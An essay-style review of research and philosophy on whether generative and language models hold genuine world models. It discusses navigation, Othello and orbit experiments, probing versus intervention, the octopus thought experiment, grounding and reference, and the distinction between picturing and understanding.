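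### Good directions from an impossible map

A model can predict accurately without having an accurate map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. Given a starting point and a destination, the networks nearly always produced legal turns and reached the destination. The researchers then reconstructed the street map that would fit a network's directions. It contained streets that don't exist, some of which had impossible orientations or ran over other streets.

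The flaw would not have been obvious on ordinary trips, but detours exposed it. When the researchers forced a network trained on shortest routes to take an unplanned turn about one time in a hundred, its success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random wandering coped much better. In the same study, Othello networks trained on random games had more coherent models than those trained on championship games. Expert players and sensible drivers use only a minority of the possible moves and routes, so a network can predict what they do without modelling the others correctly.

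The taxi network is not a counterexample to the theorem about general agents, which doesn't apply to it because an agent that can't recover from a wrong turn is much worse than the best agent at long sequences of goals. The network resembles the person who catches a train because their watch is fast. It succeeds in familiar circumstances even though its implied map is wrong, and its failure after a small disturbance shows that the map wasn't the reason for its success.

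Vafa and a partly different group extended this work to planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to continue orbits, and it did so accurately even for ones it hadn't seen. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. If the network had computed orbits from this law, adapting it to predict the force on a planet should have been easy.

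After this extra training, the network's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed depending on which set of data the network was applied to. The researchers concluded that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb rather than one compact model.

It is possible to have a picture of the solar system without computing forces. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately decades before Newton explained them, and nobody would say he had no such picture. The network may well keep a similarly accurate record of where each planet is. But Kepler's laws were the same for every planet, whereas the variation between sets of data suggests that the network has no single regularity of its own in place of Newton's. It may therefore have a good picture of the planets' positions but a poor one, or none, of what governs them.

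### From a match to a representation

In the Othello experiment, the probes showed that the network's activity matched the board, but only the intervention showed that the network used this information. Many findings about language models show only a match of this kind.

Williams discusses two examples. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts that mentioned colours and compared the models' activity with a standard scheme for how colours look to people. They found a modest but statistically significant match between similarities in activity and similarities in appearance. For example, if turquoise looks more like green than like red, the activity for "turquoise" tended to be closer to the activity for "green". Gurnee and Tegmark later read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the activity of language models. Along some directions in this activity,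 the states for events were arranged in date order.

A match between a network's states and the world could be a coincidence or arise indirectly. People tend to write about turquoise and teal in similar sentences, so a network that has learned only these writing habits will have similar states for the two words. Its states would also match the colours, but their match with the writing would explain everything the network does. Williams therefore wants evidence that the system uses the match with the world and succeeds because of it.

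Suppose researchers changed a language model's internal activity so that a probe placed Lisbon in Finland. If the model then gave wrong answers about Lisbon's distance from Madrid, neighbouring countries and hours of daylight in December, that would be good evidence that it used the location. If its answers stayed the same, the probe would have found a correlation between the activity and Lisbon's location that the model doesn't use to answer any of these questions.

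Richens and colleagues warn of possible circular reasoning. Researchers who assume that a system will adapt sensibly to changes in its environment have already assumed that it has a causal model. The researchers who studied a network trained on Othello didn't have to assume this, because they counted the network's errors in a test it could have failed.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) states similar requirements more exactly. An inner state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small disturbances, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the printer's. Someone who finds their way with it exploits only the information about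 the streets, so on Yetman's account the map doesn't represent the ink. Yetman argues that language models meet the conditions in at least some cases, but leaves open whether the models represent the world or only features of text.

Unlike Shea, Yetman doesn't require that the information lead to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but it would be strange to conclude that they have no map. This is a good point about having a picture, but researchers who have to find out what an unfamiliar network represents still need some cases in which using the state correctly leads to the right result.

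### Contact with the world through text

Even if a language model uses its inner structure, that structure might be only about words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this problem in 2020 with a story about an octopus, which Williams retells. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages usually follow which, and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. It can reply plausibly to a message about coconuts even though it has never encountered a coconut.

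Williams thinks the coconut story is most convincing if a system's internal state can be about coconuts only through causal contact with them. Structural correspondence could also make a state about something, but only if the system has a task for which the correspondence matters, and a text-only model seems to have only the task of producing text. Williams considers this a real challenge, but still takes seriously the possibility that such models represent the world.

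In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the important one is reference, the connection between an inner state and the thing it is about. They propose that some language models have this connection because of how they were trained, particularly if people rated their answers.

Suppose people know that the Tagus flows through Lisbon and therefore reward a model for saying so. Training then preserves the inner states that produced the answer, partly because those states match the geography of Portugal. On theories like Shea's, this can give the states the function of matching that geography, and a state with that function can be wrong. The octopus could acquire such functions too if the islanders punished it for false reports about coconuts.

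This works only to the extent that people reward true answers. The argument is therefore strongest where raters check the facts, or where training tests answers against something other than opinion, for example by running a program the model has written.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A network can learn to pair pictures of coconuts with the word "coconut" without acquiring the functions that reference requires. Similarly, a robot vacuum's floor plan isn't about the living room just because the robot has a camera.

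### Pictures and understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything. Gupta and Pruthi argue that even a perfect world model wouldn't be enough for understanding. They don't deny that AI systems could understand things, but they think it would require more than tracking objects and predicting how they change.

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes. Someone sets up a row of 641 dominoes as its input, and the falling dominoes test whether 641 has any divisors other than 1 and itself. One domino would fall only if the computer found such a divisor, and it stays standing. A model that tracked every domino could explain this by the fact that no neighbouring domino hit it. But the best explanation is that 641 is prime, a fact that a list of standing and fallen dominoes would not include.

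Henri Poincaré observed that people can check that every step of a proof is valid without understanding why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof about which prime numbers are the sum of two squares, and according to Gupta and Pruthi, many mathematicians can verify it easily but struggle to understand it. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that the same is true of physical theories. To explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies, Niels Bohr proposed that electrons jump between fixed orbits. A person who can imagine the jumps but has never heard of the frequencies doesn't understand what the theory was meant to explain.

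Gupta and Pruthi seem to be right that there is more to understanding than an accurate model of the objects involved. An obvious reply is that a world model could also include the fact that 641 is prime. They answer that if a model may include any abstract idea that turns out to be useful, the claim that understanding consists in having a world model explains less and becomes harder to test.

Although they write that "picturing is not understanding", a picture can be true without providing understanding. A model of the dominoes that showed a fallen domino where one was standing would be wrong about that domino, whether or not anything in the model corresponded to prime numbers. Similarly, a driver can have an accurate map of a city's one-way streets without knowing why the council made them one-way.
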